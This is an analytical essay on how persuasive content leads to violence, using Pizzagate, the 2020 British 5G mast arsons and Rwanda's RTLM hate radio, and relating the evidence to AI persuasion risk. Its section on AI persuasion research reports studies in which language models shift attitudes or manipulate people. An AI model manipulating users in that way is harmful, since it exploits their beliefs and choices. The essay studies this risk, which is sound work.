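# When Persuasive Content Leads to Physical Violence, and What That Implies for AI Persuasion Risk

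## The steps between seeing a message and committing violence

Persuasive content is any message that changes what people believe or favour, or moves them to act. It can be a radio broadcast, a rumour, a video or a conversation with a chatbot. Governments and AI developers worry that AI systems will make such content cheaper to produce and more convincing, and that it will lead to physical violence, among other harms. This violence includes attacks on people and, as a separate category, arson and other attacks on property. Researchers who study propaganda and terrorism have long asked how often persuasive content leads to violence, and they have not settled the question.

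Pizzagate, a rumour from the 2016 US presidential election, shows how hard it is to link belief to violence. A rumour here means an unverified claim that people pass on to make sense of an uncertain or threatening situation. This one claimed that people close to Hillary Clinton's campaign ran a child sex ring from Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. YouGov's *Belief in conspiracy theories depends largely on which side of the spectrum* reports that more than a third of American adults called the claim probably or definitely true in a December 2016 poll. Two men attacked the restaurant. That same month, Edgar Maddison Welch walked in with a loaded rifle and fired at a locked door, injuring no one. *North Carolina Man Sentenced to Four-Year Prison Term For Armed Assault*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, states that the rumour motivated him "at least in part".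 Ryan Jaselskis set a fire there in 2019 and was sentenced to four years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020). Prosecutors gave no motive for the arson, DCist reported, though a video about a "Satanic global pedophile ring" had been posted to his parents' YouTube account about an hour earlier.

The poll probably exaggerates how many people believed the story. Slate Star Codex's *Bush Did North Dakota* (2020) puts overall agreement at 38 percent, but notes that the question had no "unsure" option and that most of those who agreed chose "probably". Still, the United States had roughly 250 million adults, so even if only one in a thousand of those who agreed had meant it, there would have been tens of thousands of believers, compared with two attackers.

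### From exposure to act

The path from a message to an attack has roughly six steps:

1. Exposure: someone sees, hears or reads the message, whether or not they believe it.
2. Acceptance: they come to think it is true.
3. Justification: they come to think that violence would be a right response.
4. Intention: they decide to take part themselves.
5. Means and opportunity: they have a weapon, or a crowd to join, and can reach a target.
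6. The act.

Welch seems to have gone through all six steps, the later ones within days. The dates come from FBI agent Justin Holgate's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (2016). On 1 December Welch visited YouTube pages on his phone and texted his girlfriend that he had been researching Pizzagate and it was making him "sick". That evening he urged two friends to watch too. The next afternoon he wrote to one of them about "raiding a pedo ring" and perhaps sacrificing a few lives to save many. On 4 December he drove from North Carolina to Washington with three loaded guns, searched the restaurant for hidden rooms, found no captive children and surrendered.

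Nearly everyone else stopped at an earlier step, many of them at a belief that didn't change what they did. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide a person's actions, from reflective ones, which a person professes without acting on them. The Conversation's *Conspiracy theories are dangerous even if they don't affect behaviour* retells one of his examples, an online reviewer who endorsed the Pizzagate story, complained about the pizza, and mentioned having brought the children along. A poll on Pizzagate would count both that reviewer and Welch as believers.

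Others accept the claim, and even the violence, but do nothing violent themselves. McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, separates radicalization of opinion (coming to hold extreme views, including that violence is justified) from radicalization of action (coming to take part in illegal or violent acts, with or without such views), and pictures them as two separate pyramids. He writes that 99 percent of people with extreme ideas never move to extreme action, though the figure seems to be shorthand for "nearly all" rather than a measurement. Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen (2022), in *The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) Model of Violent Extremism*, similarly criticize the field's older conveyor belt and staircase metaphors for treating sympathy for violence and involvement in it as the same thing. Sympathizers may be unwilling or unable to take part. *Beyond binary*, a study of roles in terrorism,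 reviews research finding that even among people convicted of jihadi-inspired terrorism in US courts, most had no part in planning or carrying out an attack.

People can also skip steps. McCauley's other piece of evidence against a simple path is that many individuals turn to extreme action before they adopt extreme ideas. They join a militant group because someone they love is in it, or out of loneliness, or for status and risk. A crowd works in much the same way. Someone whose friends are throwing stones may throw one without having heard the claim that brought the crowd together. There is a hint of this in Welch's messages. One friend joked about freeing "oppressed pizza" from an "evil pizza joint", and texted "I'm in" minutes later, before the videos Welch wanted to discuss in the morning could have done much work. (Neither friend appears in Holgate's account of the attack itself.)

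Opportunity can also come first and produce the motive. McCauley describes a doctor named al-Balawi who praised suicide bombing online for months without acting. Jordanian intelligence officers then forced him to go to Pakistan and make contact with militants, who offered him a bomb vest. He wrote that he would be ashamed not to take it, and he used it to kill several CIA officers.

Persuasion changes what someone believes or favours through communication, so it mostly affects acceptance and justification. Mobilization gets people to act on views they already hold, so it affects the later steps. A message can mobilize people without changing their minds, for instance by giving an angry group a time and a place. Surveys of the general public will tend to miss this, because the people mobilized are few and their opinions don't change. This is presumably part of why a *Nature* article on the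 harms of online misinformation recommends measuring exposure and mobilization among extremist fringes, as Reissman reports in *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*.

### What AI persuasion research measures

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and to whom. In an AI persuasion threat model, a system writes messages or converses with a user, the user's beliefs or choices change, and someone is harmed as a result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard vocabulary. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, and it includes physical harm among the possible results. Its definitions cover outputs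 likely to change people's "behaviours, beliefs, or preferences", so a system can meet them by shifting opinions alone. Anyone using them in a threat model then has to assume the remaining steps to physical harm.

Some threat models consider only changes in opinion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion, and in its experiment on reversing attitudes, models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Other threat models start with violence. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) rates content by its potential to trigger violence or help justify it, and flags two AI-generated examples with false material about Muslims and the "patriots" who combat them. These ratings assess the content and don't include observations of what viewers did after seeing it.

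Most of the evidence on these steps is about attitudes rather than behaviour. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, find that most studies of persuasion by large language models treat it as short-term attitude change, measured with surveys before and after a conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies whose outcomes include attitudes, support for policies, intentions and how effective readers found a message. Research on misinformation had the same gap before chatbots arrived. Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, reviewed 555 papers and found that most took belief as the main outcome and few studied behaviour directly.

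Recent studies of AI persuasion have begun to measure behaviour as well as attitudes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) scores changes in belief and behaviour separately, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes donations of real money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between an AI conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. If that result holds more widely, a high score for changing attitudes is a poor guide even to whether people will sign a petition.

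Signing a petition is a long way from committing violence, and the steps closest to violence will remain the least tested. No ethics board would let researchers try to persuade people to commit assault. Violence is also too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. If one person in a million attacks someone after seeing a message, the expected number of attackers in a trial with 15,000 participants is 0.015. Evidence on these last steps therefore has to come from events that nobody designed as experiments.

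### Three questions about cause

Anyone who wants to know whether content caused an attack has to ask:

1. Did exposure come before the intention?
2. Would the act have happened anyway?
3. What share of the violence is attributable to the content?

The order of events is hard to establish, even with a man's phone in evidence. Holgate concluded that Welch had been contemplating a violent confrontation since at least 1 December, the same day as the first text about Pizzagate in the affidavit. Welch wrote that day that he "had been" researching it, so he had come across the rumour earlier, but the affidavit does not give the date. He told police that he had read about it online and heard about it from other people and on the radio. He also told them that he had gone to "investigate", which is hard to reconcile with the text about a raid. In whole populations, violence can also lead to content.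 *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (2021) covers research on how offline events drive hate speech online.

Without the rumour, Welch had no apparent reason to take a rifle to that restaurant, though he might have taken it somewhere else. Before he named the cause that evening, the joking friend had asked if they were off to "save the Indians from the pipeline". That may have been only banter, or the friends may already have been looking for somebody to rescue. Content can affect the target and the day of an attack without increasing the total amount of violence, and a single case rarely shows whether it also caused violence that would not otherwise have happened.

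The attributable share is the fraction of the violence that would not have happened without the content. It equals (V − V₀) / V, where V is the violence that occurred and V₀ is the violence that would have occurred without the content. If there were 100 attacks and 80 would have happened anyway, the share is 20 percent. Researchers cannot observe V₀, so they have to estimate it from a comparison. Shares for different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. An attack that needed both a rumour and a gun is wholly attributable to each, because removing either would have prevented it. A rumour can therefore be only part of the motive for an attack that would not have happened without it.

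### Why "every attacker had seen it" proves nothing

After an attack, investigators often find that the attackers had all seen the same material. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that has seen the material. Suppose two towns each have 100,000 adults and 20 attackers.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who saw the video | 95,000 | 10,000 |
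| Attackers who had seen it | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Attackers per 10,000 viewers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Attackers per 10,000 non-viewers | 0 | 1.1 |

The fact that every attacker in Town A had seen the video would make headlines, but it is weak evidence that the video caused the attacks, because 95 percent of the town had seen it. If the video had no effect, each attacker would still have a 95 percent chance of having seen it, and the chance that all 20 had would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. The lack of attackers among the 5,000 non-viewers is also weak evidence, since at the viewers' rate they would have produced only about one.

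In Town B, half the attackers never saw the video, but the evidence that it led to violence is much stronger, because viewers attacked at nine times the rate of non-viewers. At the non-viewers' rate, the 10,000 viewers would have included about 1.1 attackers instead of 10. If viewers and non-viewers were otherwise alike, the video accounts for the other 8.9 attackers, or about 44 percent of the total of 20.

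Studies that look only at violent cases cannot make this comparison, because they leave out people who saw the material and did not become violent. Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the outcome. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) aimed to correct it in terrorism research, where an earlier review had found only six studies with control groups. It compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of an online survey panel, 706 of whom were asked the most sensitive questions directly. About one in five of those 706 had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda. Suppose that every attacker had done so, and that one adult in a million becomes an attacker. Learning that a person has engaged with propaganda then raises the probability that they will become an attacker from one in a million to about five in a million.

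The terrorists still scored higher than the panel members on every exposure measure except reading propaganda by earlier lone attackers and reading material about them. But the panel members reported more broken promises and money troubles than the terrorists' files showed. A researcher who had read only the files might have mistaken these ordinary misfortunes for warning signs. Some of the gap in reported misfortunes is surely an artefact, as Clemmow and colleagues acknowledge, because the panel members answered for themselves, while the terrorists' data came from court papers and news reports that seldom mention a broken promise. The panel was also not a representative sample.

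Studies of episodes have the same selection problem as studies of people. Police, journalists and eventually academics look into a rumour that ends in a killing, but hardly anyone looks into the thousands that die out without violence. A collection of notorious cases can therefore show how content contributed to violence, but not how often that kind of content does so.

### Natural experiments and spillover

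Even with non-attackers included, the comparison assumes that viewers and non-viewers were otherwise alike. Usually they were not, because people who already lean towards violence look for violent material. Random assignment would remove this difference. Where it is impossible, researchers look for a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident of nature or technology instead. If a hill blocks a radio signal, the villagers behind it did not choose to miss the broadcast, so their villages can stand in for V₀. The design fails if the accident also affects violence in another way, for example if the hill keeps armed men out. Few such studies exist because suitable accidents are rare. *Conspiracy to Commit* (2025) describes the empirical evidence linking conspiracy theories to offline crime as limited.

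Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if there is spillover, meaning that people who saw the content influenced others who didn't. Suppose the ten attackers in Town B who never saw the video had all gone along with friends who had. The calculation above treats their violence as something that would have happened anyway. But without the video they would have stayed home too, so the attributable share would be closer to 100 percent than to 44. Researchers therefore often compare whole villages or towns instead of individuals, which includes the effect on friends but leaves far fewer units to compare.

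## The 2020 arson attacks on British phone masts

In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts. Officials blamed a rumour that 5G, the newest generation of mobile network, was causing or spreading COVID-19. By 11 June the trade body Mobile UK had counted 94 arson attacks on telecoms equipment and more than 250 incidents of abuse linked to 5G conspiracy theories, Mobile News reported. The fires were attacks on property, but phone engineers also faced harassment, and the count of abuse incidents doesn't separate shouting from assault. The communications regulator, Ofcom, was surveying the public every week at the time, so this case has an unusual feature, a measure of exposure to the rumour that can be compared with the number of attacks.

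### Ten weeks of talk, then fires

Before the pandemic, campaigners had blamed 5G for cancer and infertility, and a few people had already attacked masts. Campaigners then began to blame 5G for the virus too. *Burning Cell Towers, Out of Baseless Fear They Spread the Virus* (Satariano and Alba, 2020) describes a tweet of 19 January in which a user pointed to Wuhan's 5G base stations and wondered whether the outbreak was really a disease. Three days later, a Belgian news site quoted a doctor who hinted at the same link, and the article reached up to 115,000 people before the publisher deleted it. The idea reached much larger audiences in March. The ten most popular YouTube videos on the theme posted that month drew over 5.8 million views, and the actors Woody Harrelson and John Cusack shared the idea with their followers.

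Local events gave people in Britain more reason to pay attention to claims about 5G. In January the government had allowed the Chinese company Huawei to set up 5G infrastructure. After the lockdown order of 23 March, some believers decided that the lockdown's real purpose was to let companies put up masts unseen. On 2 April equipment burned in Belfast and Birmingham, and the next night there were two fires in Liverpool about an hour apart.

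More than ten weeks passed between that first tweet and the first fires of the wave, so circulation alone was evidently not enough to cause them. Unlike the early posts, the later ones were mobilization rather than persuasion. People shared and celebrated videos of burning masts on Facebook, and when one user posted photographs of a mast under construction, a commenter replied "Light it up".

The attacks quickly became less frequent. BBC's *Coronavirus*, published the week after Easter, reports 20 suspected arson attacks over the holiday weekend, fewer than the weekend before. Mobile UK's running total was "more than 50" around 21 April, according to the BBC, and 87 on 26 May, according to The Canary's *Around 90 mast attacks recorded during coronavirus lockdown* (2020). With 94 by 11 June, these totals average at least 2.5 fires a day in the first three weeks of April, about one a day until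 late May, and fewer than one every two days after that.

These dates allow a crude estimate of the share of fires attributable to the rumour. If mast fires had occurred at the early June rate of seven in 16 days without the rumour, there would have been about 35 over the 80 days from the start of lockdown. That leaves 59 of the 94, or 63 percent, attributable to the rumour. The true share could easily be higher, because the rumour was presumably behind some of the June fires too. It could be lower if empty streets and idle evenings would have led to more arson in April even without the rumour. A monthly count of mast fires from 2019 would give a much better estimate of V₀.

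The number of attacks is uncertain. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2023) mentions one dataset with 159 attacks from February to July 2020 and another with 149 from April to November. Ofcom says it cannot confirm the accuracy of either and will not speculate about motives. Foreign reports give some reason to think that the rumour mattered. The BBC reported four incidents in the Netherlands in the week up to Easter Saturday, and in one of them the arsonists painted an anti-5G slogan on the damaged equipment. Relative to population, that is not far below the British figure for Easter, although the Netherlands had no dispute of its own over Boris Johnson's decision on Huawei.

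### Attacks per person exposed

Ofcom's *Covid-19 news and information* (2020) covers an online survey of about 2,100 people from 10 to 12 April, just over a week after the first fires. Half of them had come across theories linking 5G to the virus in the previous week. The sample represents only the 87 percent of the population who are online, or about 47 million of the roughly 54 million people aged 16 or over in the UK. Half of that group is 23.5 million people, so the 94 arson attacks amount to one for every 250,000 people exposed to the theories.

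The number of people exposed is uncertain, partly because anyone who read an article debunking the claim had also "come across" it. When Ofcom asked in late June how the claim had been presented, 37 percent of those who had come across it said they had seen it presented as true and 45 percent said they had seen it presented as false (they could give more than one answer). The BBC took the 50 percent to mean half of those who had seen any misinformation, which would halve the number exposed, but Ofcom's own reports treat it as half of all respondents.

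| Who counts as exposed | People | Arson attacks per million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who met the claim in that April week | 23.5 million | 4 |
| The same, on the BBC's reading of the survey | 11.75 million | 8 |
| Those who saw it presented as true, using the June figure of 37 percent | 8.7 million | 11 |

The number of attackers may differ from the number of attacks. A witness saw three people run from one burning mast. If every fire had three attackers and none of them attacked twice, the rate in the first row would become 12 attackers per million. On any of these assumptions, more than 99.99 percent of the people who came across the claim set no fires. The survey also covers only one week, and exposure over the whole spring must have been wider, which would lower the rates further.

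The calculation cannot show whether the claim caused the fires because, unlike the Town B example, it includes no attack rate for people who never heard the claim. The claim could have caused all 94 fires (an attributable share of 100 percent) even though more than 23 million people heard it and set no fires. The low rate does mean that knowing a person had heard the claim was almost useless for predicting arson.

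Arson didn't fall at the same rate as exposure to the claim, either. Ofcom found that the share of people who had come across the claim in the past week fell to 30 percent by the end of May and 21 percent by late June. Between mid-April and early June, exposure fell by two-fifths, while the daily number of fires fell by about four-fifths. Something besides the size of the audience was affecting the number of fires. Phone companies had added security, Facebook had begun to remove the claim, and a burning mast was no longer a novelty, but the figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these contributed.

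### What the courts heard

The best evidence about an individual arsonist comes from the case of Michael Whitty, a 47-year-old father of three. Mobile Europe's *Man receives three-year jail sentence for mast fire* describes him as the first person in the UK to be prosecuted for such an attack. On 4 April he used firelighters to burn the equipment box of a Vodafone mast in Kirkby, near Liverpool, and left behind gloves with his DNA on them. The mast was out of action for 11 days.

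Whitty pleaded guilty, and his barrister told the court that he had a genuinely held view about the masts. Evidence from his phone supports this. The BBC's report of the sentencing mentions searches for 5G technology and discussions of it in chat groups, and The Independent's *Coronavirus* adds that he had searched for links between the network and the pandemic before the attack. Exposure therefore came before the act. Neither report says when he first searched or when he decided to start a fire, so he may have held the belief for months or only days. The judge found a "high degree of planning and premeditation", which makes a sudden impulse unlikely.

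Whitty also had 29 previous convictions, including for assault and possession of a firearm, so he didn't need a rumour to make him willing to break the law. The rumour may have given a target, and a reason that felt respectable, to someone already somewhat inclined to carry out an attack.

Copying probably played a part as well. Whitty's phone held photos and videos of other masts around Liverpool, and his fire came the day after two others in the city. The court heard that it was one of 13 attacks on Merseyside masts. Those 13 make up 14 percent of the 94 fires that Mobile UK counted, though Merseyside has only about 2 percent of the UK's population. The claim was available everywhere, so this concentration suggests a local cause, such as arsonists inspired by fires nearby or a few people who lit several. Police never traced the two who ran from the Kirkby mast with Whitty, so we don't know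 whether they shared his views or just went along with him. One conviction is also thin evidence about 94 fires, particularly because Whitty, who forgot his gloves, may have been less careful than other arsonists.

Two later plots involved very different people. Christine Grayson, from York, was a charity fundraiser whom the judge called a "person of good character". She began posting warnings about 5G in 2021 or 2022, after the main wave of fires, and had come to believe that the masts were linked to the COVID-19 vaccine. The Independent reported that she posted videos of burning masts, talked of needing a "sabotage team", and considered using angle grinders and expanding foam. She never got beyond planning. A jury convicted her in June 2023 of conspiracy to commit criminal damage, according to Counter Terrorism Policing. The jury cleared her co-defendant, Darren Reynolds, of that conspiracy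 but convicted him of terrorism offences, including encouraging terrorism.

EMSOU's *Man jailed for more than six years* (2023), a police statement, describes the other plotter as a Leicestershire man who used to install and maintain radio masts and who planned coordinated attacks on phone, radio and television masts and on roads. Police said he was motivated by mistrust of authority. The 5G rumour was not about radio or television masts, so in his case it looks like at most one part of a wider grievance.

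### The survey of 601 Britons

In *Pylons ablaze*, the psychologists Jolley and Paterson (2020) tested whether people who believed the rumour were more likely to approve of the attacks. They surveyed 601 UK residents through the online panel Prolific on 10 April, while the attacks were still going on, and preregistered their analyses, meaning they recorded in advance which tests they would run. They hypothesised that belief in the 5G theory is associated with anger, that anger is associated with support for violence (in which they included arson), and that this second link is strongest in paranoid people.

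Almost every measure used a scale from 1 to 7. Five items covered belief in the theory, for example that the truth about 5G and COVID-19 "is being kept from the public". Fifteen measured how angry respondents felt at that moment, and twenty measured paranoia, the belief that others intend to harm you. Respondents also read a short news passage about the fires in Birmingham, Liverpool and Melling, then rated how justified the fires were and how likely they would be to do such things. Further questions covered specific violent responses to the supposed link between 5G and COVID-19, including arson on private property, as well as violence in general.

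Believers approved of the violence more. Belief had a correlation of 0.53 with seeing the real fires as justified and 0.31 with willingness to do something similar, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the longer list of violent acts, the correlations were 0.30 for justification and 0.18 for willingness. Approval was still rare. The average rating was 1.72 for whether the fires were justified and 1.23 for willingness to take part, where 1 is the lowest possible answer.

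The link through anger was present but very small. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. After controls for age, gender, education, experience of COVID-19 and general conspiracy thinking, each extra point of belief went with 0.44 extra points on whether the fires were justified. Only 0.01 of that, or about 2 percent, ran through anger. For willingness, it was 0.01 out of 0.19. Mobile News reported a "strong correlation" between belief and bursts of anger, but the correlation was 0.16.

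Paranoia had the predicted effect, but it was similarly small. The path through anger was indistinguishable from zero among people low in paranoia and reached about 0.01 among the most paranoid, where it was only marginally significant for justifying the real fires. Jolley and Paterson found a similar pattern when they replaced the 5G theory with a general tendency to believe in conspiracies and asked about violence in general, although paranoia then affected only justification, not willingness. They conclude that anger explains why belief goes with support for violence, but their numbers fit better with a mostly direct link between the two. The choice of measure may partly explain the weak result, since a mood scale filled in during a lockdown picks up much besides anger at phone companies. Jolley and Paterson suggest measuring anger at a particular group instead.

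None of this shows that belief caused arson. The survey questioned people only once, so approval could have come first. Someone who enjoyed the videos of burning masts had a motive to find the theory convincing. A third factor, such as distrust of the government, could also have produced both belief and approval, though the control for conspiracy thinking partly addresses this. Jolley and Paterson call for experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

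A sample of only 601 people is also very unlikely to include an arsonist. Women made up 73 percent of the respondents and the average age was 34, so hardly any respondents can have resembled Whitty. The survey came closer to measuring radicalization of opinion than of action.

### Do surveys overstate support for violence?

Such ratings are disputed even as a measure of opinion. For *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people. Earlier surveys had put American support for political violence between 8 and 40 percent. Westwood and colleagues described specific crimes instead of asking about "violence" in the abstract, and checked whether respondents had taken in what they read. The typical estimate fell from 18.5 percent to 2.9 percent. Most of the excess came from people clicking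 more or less at random. When nearly everyone's true answer is "never", random clicks can only push the total up. Inattention also inflated the link between support for violence and the traits thought to predict it, by a factor of about four.

Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose own surveys were among those criticized, replied that support is conditional. People who reject violence today may accept it if, say, the other side attacks first, and a question about one particular crime will not identify them. Westwood and colleagues answered that surveys measure any attitude this rare poorly, because even a small error rate can produce more false reports of support than there are real supporters. Both points can be true, since a survey can provide some evidence of what people might come to excuse and still be badly wrong about how many excuse it now.

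The mast survey may have the same problem. The average willingness to commit acts on the longer list was 1.04 on a seven-point scale. Eight careless respondents out of 601, averaging 4, would produce that result even if everyone else had answered 1. About 46 such respondents, or 8 percent of the sample, would produce the 1.23 average for acts like the real fires, which is less plausible but not absurd.

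One result suggests that careless answers don't fully explain the link with belief. People who click at random do so on every question, so they should also have produced a correlation between belief in the 5G theory and support for violence in general, but the two correlations were 0.03 and −0.04. Believers were more supportive of violence than other people only when it was aimed at the thing they blamed for the pandemic. Kalmoe and Mason's point about conditions applies here, because a person who thinks that a mast is killing the neighbours may see burning it as self-defence.

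### Why phone masts

The 5G conspiracy theory blamed phone masts, which stood near believers' homes, while most conspiracy theories blame people whom a believer will never meet. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2024) puts the number of towers with 4G and 5G equipment at 73,930, about one for every 900 people. An attacker needed only firelighters and a time when few people were around, not a gun or a journey like Edgar Welch's drive to Washington.

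Phone companies told Satariano and Alba that in many cases vandals had damaged older equipment instead of 5G. Only around 3,000 base stations in the UK provided 5G in 2020, and it was unclear whether the mast Whitty attacked had any 5G equipment.

Burning a mast is also probably easier to justify than attacking a person, because the harm comes later and the arsonist doesn't see it. One of the masts attacked over Easter served the Nightingale hospital in Birmingham, and a fire in Huddersfield that week destroyed equipment used by the emergency services. Ofcom's *Clearing up the myths around 5G and the coronavirus* (2020) warned that damage to masts makes it harder for people to call for help.

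These explanations are plausible but untested. One test would be to check whether isolated masts burned more often than those in public view. Outside researchers cannot easily do this because Ofcom has refused to release the exact locations of the attacks, citing national security and the risk of further attacks.

Attacks on masts continued after the pandemic. In west Belfast, the fire service counted 13 incidents involving masts between January 2023 and December 2024, according to the news report *5G mast in west Belfast deliberately set on fire*. After a fire late on 7 September 2025, the Police Service of Northern Ireland arrested a man in his 40s on suspicion of arson and described the fire as the latest in a series.

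These fires resemble the 2020 attacks in several ways. They hit the same targets, late at night, and clustered in one area of a city where some of the first masts burned. But they happened without a surge in exposure like the one in 2020, when the pandemic put the claim in front of half the online population in a single week. A small group of committed believers could be responsible, and so could local arsonists who have learned that masts burn easily. The choice of target isn't enough to establish the motive. In Whitty's case, the evidence of motive came from his phone and his guilty plea.

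## Hate radio and the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda in 1994, a radio station urged its listeners to kill, but hills blocked its signal in many villages. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used these differences in reception to estimate how much of the genocide the station caused. He attributes about 51,000 participants to the broadcasts, roughly 10 percent of the total. Nobody could make a similar comparison for the 5G rumour, because it was available everywhere in Britain.

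### The station and the organizers

In 1991 about 10 percent of Rwandans were Tutsi, and most of the rest were Hutu. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of Tutsi refugees, invaded in October 1990. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and within days Hutu extremists took over the government. According to Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story*, a small elite then used the state to "incite - or force" tens of thousands of people to kill. Within a hundred days they killed more than half a million people, three quarters of the country's Tutsi. Two state-sponsored militias, organized down to the village level, did most of the killing, and large numbers of civilians joined in with machetes and clubs. The genocide ended in July, when the RPF defeated the army and the militias.

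Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) belonged to the same political circle. Hutu hardliners planned it in 1992, after opposition parties had pushed the national station, Radio Rwanda, towards neutrality. It went on air in July 1993, or in August according to Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice*. Its founders included a vice-president of the Interahamwe, one of the two militias. The station was nominally private but used equipment from government ministries. It won listeners with lively music, gossip and phone-ins. A former director of Radio Rwanda compared its programmes to a conversation over banana beer, where nothing said has to be true.

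Before April 1994, presenters reported rebel atrocities, accused Tutsi civilians of conspiring with the rebels, and called both groups *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. After the president's death, they called for extermination. In some broadcasts, they named people to attack and described where to find them.

In *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), appeals judges at the UN tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) upheld the finding that broadcasts after 6 April "contributed significantly" to acts of genocide. They overturned the same finding for earlier broadcasts because the evidence did not establish it beyond reasonable doubt. A significant contribution could be a large or a small share of the violence, and the court did not need to decide which. RTLM founder Ferdinand Nahimana remained convicted of incitement to genocide, which is punishable even if nobody acts on it.

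### How hills can replace random assignment

RTLM's founders chose where to put its transmitters, so simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading. The main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the northwest, near the hardliners' political base. Fewer Tutsis lived in the north, and the RPF was advancing from there, so more of the violence against Tutsis took place in the south. Villages with good reception would therefore tend to have less violence even if the radio had increased it.

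Yanagizawa-Drott dealt with this in four steps:

1. He used radio engineers' software to predict the signal in every 90-by-90-metre square of the country, based on the transmitters' position and power and the shape of the land. A village's coverage is the share of its area where an ordinary radio would have worked.
2. He controlled for each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and how hilly it was, since all of these affect reception and might also affect violence.
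3. He compared villages only with others in the same commune, a district of about ten villages. The remaining differences in coverage came mostly from whether a hill happened to stand between the transmitter and the village.
4. He tested whether villages with more coverage had more participants in the genocide.

Two villages in one commune, at the same height and the same distance from Mount Muhe, could differ in reception because of a ridge many kilometres away, which makes this a natural experiment. (A later study of Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany made similar use of internet outages.) To check whether the ridges were linked to violence in some other way, Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether the remaining differences in coverage were related to the village characteristics he could measure. He found no link, which is reassuring, but coverage could still be related to characteristics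 he couldn't measure.

The number of participants came from the gacaca courts, local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try people accused of genocide crimes. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls militia violence, and about 433,000 ordinary citizens for what he calls individual violence. The legal category for organized violence also covered planners and officials. Yanagizawa-Drott could match 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages to the other data he needed.

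Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation. Where more Tutsis died, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, so the courts may have missed more of the killers. If RTLM increased the killing, this undercount would make its effect look smaller than it was.

The model, slightly simplified, is:

log(prosecutions) = β × coverage + controls + commune effect

The estimate of β for all violence is about 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a village with full coverage had about 65 percent more participants than a similar village with none. A difference in coverage of one standard deviation, which is more typical between villages, was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participants.

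### From villages to 51,000 people

The national effect is much smaller than 65 percent because reception was poor. The average village had a signal over only 19 percent of its area, according to *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018), a critique that reanalyses the same data. Yanagizawa-Drott used his model to calculate how many prosecutions there would have been with no coverage anywhere, which is V₀ in the attributable share.

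| | People prosecuted | Attributable to RTLM | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence | 77,000 | about 22,000 | 29 percent |
| Individual violence | 433,000 | about 28,000 | 6.5 percent |
| All violence | 510,000 | about 51,000 | 9.9 percent |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The total share is far below the crude estimate of 63 percent for Britain's mast fires, but it applies to half a million prosecutions rather than 94 fires.

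The figure of 51,000 is uncertain because more than half of it comes from individual violence, for which the estimated effect is significant only at the 10 percent level. If RTLM had no effect on individual violence, chance could still produce an estimate that strong up to one time in ten. The figure also counts participants, not deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, on the speculative assumption that deaths were proportional to prosecutions. The true number could be higher, because militias probably killed more people per member than civilians did, and RTLM accounted for a much larger share of militia violence than of individual violence.

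Two further tests support the basic result. In the first, reception of Radio Rwanda had no detectable effect on violence, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to a radio signal. One weakness of this comparison is that Radio Rwanda adopted RTLM's line once the genocide had begun, according to Human Rights Watch. But power struggles left Radio Rwanda largely inactive in the opening weeks, when much of the killing took place. On the morning after the president's death, it apparently played only classical music, while RTLM gave the news.

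The other test used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 instead of court records. Women in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children. The link held only for families who lived in the village during the genocide, and the deaths were mainly of sons, which fits what is known about whom the killers targeted.

### Why the neighbours' radios mattered more

A village's own radio reception accounts for about 6,000 of the 22,000 militia participants in the table. Spillover from reception in other villages within 10 kilometres accounts for the other 16,000. Yanagizawa-Drott found no spillover beyond that distance.

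The estimated effect of radio coverage in neighbouring villages was four times that of coverage in a village itself (coefficients of 2.04 and 0.505), but the neighbouring villages had about 20 times as many people. The average village had 4,850 inhabitants, and the villages within 10 kilometres had 96,600 between them. Per person, exposure in a neighbouring village therefore had only about a fifth of the effect of exposure in the village itself.

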